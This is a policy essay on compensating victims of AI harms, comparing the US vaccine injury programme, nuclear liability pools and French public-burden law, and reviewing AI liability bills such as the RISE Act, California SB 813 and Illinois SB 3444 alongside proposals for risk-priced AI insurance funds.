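By 1 August 2026 people had filed 30,096 claims. The programme had found 13,310 eligible for payment and dismissed 13,360. It had spent about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees, and the average payment to a claimant was about $378,000.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told CBS News that the programme had come to mean "delay, denial, and systematic cruelty". The complaint about delay has some basis. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters. In September 2025, more than 3,400 claims were waiting, about two and a half years' work at the current pace.

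The totals overstate the problem of denied claims. Nearly a third of all dismissals came in 2011 and 2012. Most of these were of claims that vaccines had caused autism, a theory that special masters had already rejected in test cases. In fiscal 2025 the programme found four in five claims eligible for compensation. About 60% of all awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was to blame, so the programme sometimes pays in doubtful cases. But it isn't especially cheap. Lawyers received nearly a third of its payouts in fiscal 2025, partly because it also pays lawyers who lose if they had reasonable grounds for the claim.

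Kennedy wants to add injuries to the table. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers wrote to him objecting that he had dismissed at least half of the commission that advises on the programme. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries to US Vaccine* (2026) describes a March petition. According to the vaccine-law scholar Dorit Reiss, the petitioners treat the mere fact that the government has studied a possible harm as evidence of a link. In May the Congressional Research Service noted speculation that Kennedy might add autism.

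Adding injuries to the table helps people whom the programme wrongly refuses, but it can also make the fund pay for injuries that vaccines did not cause. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and a 2025 government estimate found that about 1 in 31 children has autism. Research does not support the claim that vaccines cause autism, but if it were added to the table and each of these children with autism received the average award, the cost would be about $44 billion a year, around 200 times what the tax raises. Experts told ProPublica that drastic changes could drive manufacturers out of the market, which Congress created the programme to prevent.

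Other changes concern evidence of vaccine injuries. In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine must use a separate programme, which had received almost 11,000 such claims by March. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that the department planned to propose a table of injuries for that programme in November.

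### Equality before public burdens

French law has a general principle that supports payments of this kind. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 requires citizens to share the cost of government fairly, and French judges concluded that the state may have to compensate someone who bears far more than a fair share of the burden of a lawful public decision. In the *Couitéas* case of 1923, a landowner in Tunisia had won a judgment allowing him to remove the people living on his land, but the government refused to send soldiers because it feared serious unrest. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the refusal was lawful but that the landowner should not have to bear the loss alone. In *La Fleurette* (1938), it extended the principle to a law that had banned a company's imitation cream to protect dairy farmers. The loss must be unusually serious and confined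 to a few people, so ordinary annoyances do not count. The claim is against the state, so it would not make a private AI developer pay. But if a legislature took away people's right to sue developers because AI was good for the country, the principle would give the few who suffered serious losses a strong case for payment from public funds.

### Which scheme would suit AI?

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares AI with both industries and doubts that the public should underwrite the risks of privately developed technology unless it clearly produces a public good, as vaccination does. That is a good argument against paying for AI accidents out of general taxation, as Price-Anderson originally did in part for nuclear accidents. It is much weaker against the present nuclear and vaccine schemes, in which each industry and its customers fund compensation for victims. A 1% levy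 on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, at their third-quarter rate, would raise about $1.1 billion a year, enough to pay more than 21,000 clinics $50,000 each.

A scheme like the vaccine programme would suit the ordinary accidents of AI agents, which will probably be numerous and mostly small. The main difficulty is proving the cause. A nurse records each dose, but the victim of a phishing email may never learn whether a person or a model wrote it. A table could help in some cases. For example, the law might presume that an agent caused any loss of data within a day of entering a company's system without permission. That presumption would not help people who cannot tell that an agent was there. If the fund paid everyone who suspected AI, developers would pay for ordinary fraud.

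Nuclear law also partly resolves uncertainty about who is responsible when several companies are involved. The fund covers anyone liable for the accident, including the makers of the reactor's parts, so victims do not have to work out which company has the money. An AI fund could likewise pay the clinic first, and the developer and the business that deployed the agent could then dispute how to divide the cost.

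For larger losses, the nuclear pool is the closer model. If five large developers shared the $15.8 billion that reactor owners would now contribute, each would owe about $3.2 billion, roughly a month's revenue for OpenAI. The pool would easily cover the break-in at Hugging Face and much larger losses. It would cover less than 2% of the trillion-dollar catastrophe in Weil's example, and compensation would be useless if superintelligence killed everyone. Developers outside the pool, such as foreign companies and groups that release models for free, could also cause losses without having paid into it.

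Both schemes depend on regulators to prevent accidents. McMillan worried that the cap would make power companies careless. Burger rejected this because each plant needed a licence after a detailed review, and because an accident would probably do more financial damage to the company than to anyone else. Vaccine makers also need government approval before selling a vaccine. AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence, and a developer whose agent steals strangers' identities would not lose its model or data centres. If Congress copied the liability cap without the licensing, it would remove one reason for developers to be careful and not replace it. A flat levy has a similar weakness, since a careful developer would pay as much per dollar of revenue as a reckless one. Contributions should therefore rise with the risk, as Weil suggests for insurance.

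### Bills that protect developers

Recent bills to limit AI developers' liability mostly include the protection in these laws but not the fund. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer, engineer or financial adviser, was using the product for a client. The developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limits, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless or dishonest. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

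Under the RISE Act, some clients would still receive compensation, because professionals would remain responsible for their own mistakes. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the delay costs the patient $300,000. The patient can claim from the doctor if the doctor should have noticed the error. But if the doctor checked the result with reasonable care, the doctor owes nothing, and the developer is immune even if it was careless. The patient would then have no one to claim from, whereas under ordinary negligence law she could try to sue the developer.

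California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models as safe. Under an early version, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. The bill did not pass that year. Certification might well have prevented some accidents, as licensing does for reactors. But a person injured by a certified model would have had to find someone else to sue, and the bill provided no fund to compensate people who could not.

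The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, SB 3444, is the furthest from the nuclear model, although it deals with disasters on a similar scale. If a nuclear accident did $2 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the country's reactor owners would pay the rest, about $16 million per reactor. If an AI model did the same damage, a developer that had published its safety plan and was merely careless would owe nothing under the bill, and the victims would have no pool to draw on. Oddly, victims could sue a careless developer for all the damage if a disaster destroyed $900 million of property and injured few people, but for none of it if the disaster destroyed $1.1 billion.

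A defender of these bills could point out that victims might recover damages from whoever misused the model, or receive disaster relief. McMillan's objection applies to both possibilities. He wrote that a future legislature may be generous, but that this is not a reliable way to provide compensation.

### Proposals for an AI fund

Some researchers have proposed schemes in which developers would still pay for their risks. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout suggests that the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk, and the scheme would reward them for honest estimates. Government money would back victims' claims, and a developer could lower its fee by making its models safer. The estimates could still be badly wrong,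 and if the fees were too low, taxpayers would cover the difference, as they would have for reactors in 1957.

Tran considers international arrangements because AI may harm people who live far from the company responsible. In one of Tran's examples, the mayor of an Australian region thought about suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a bribery scandal. He did not go through with it, but such a case raises difficult questions about which country's courts and laws apply. Tran sees promise in strict liability and shared compensation funds but does not propose a particular design, since governments competing to develop AI are unlikely to agree on one.

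One country could begin without a treaty. The Price-Anderson Act defines a nuclear incident as an event in the United States that causes harm "within or outside" it. An American AI fund that used the same definition could pay a bank in Baku that lost money because of an AI agent built in California, even if the bank had never bought anything from the developer.
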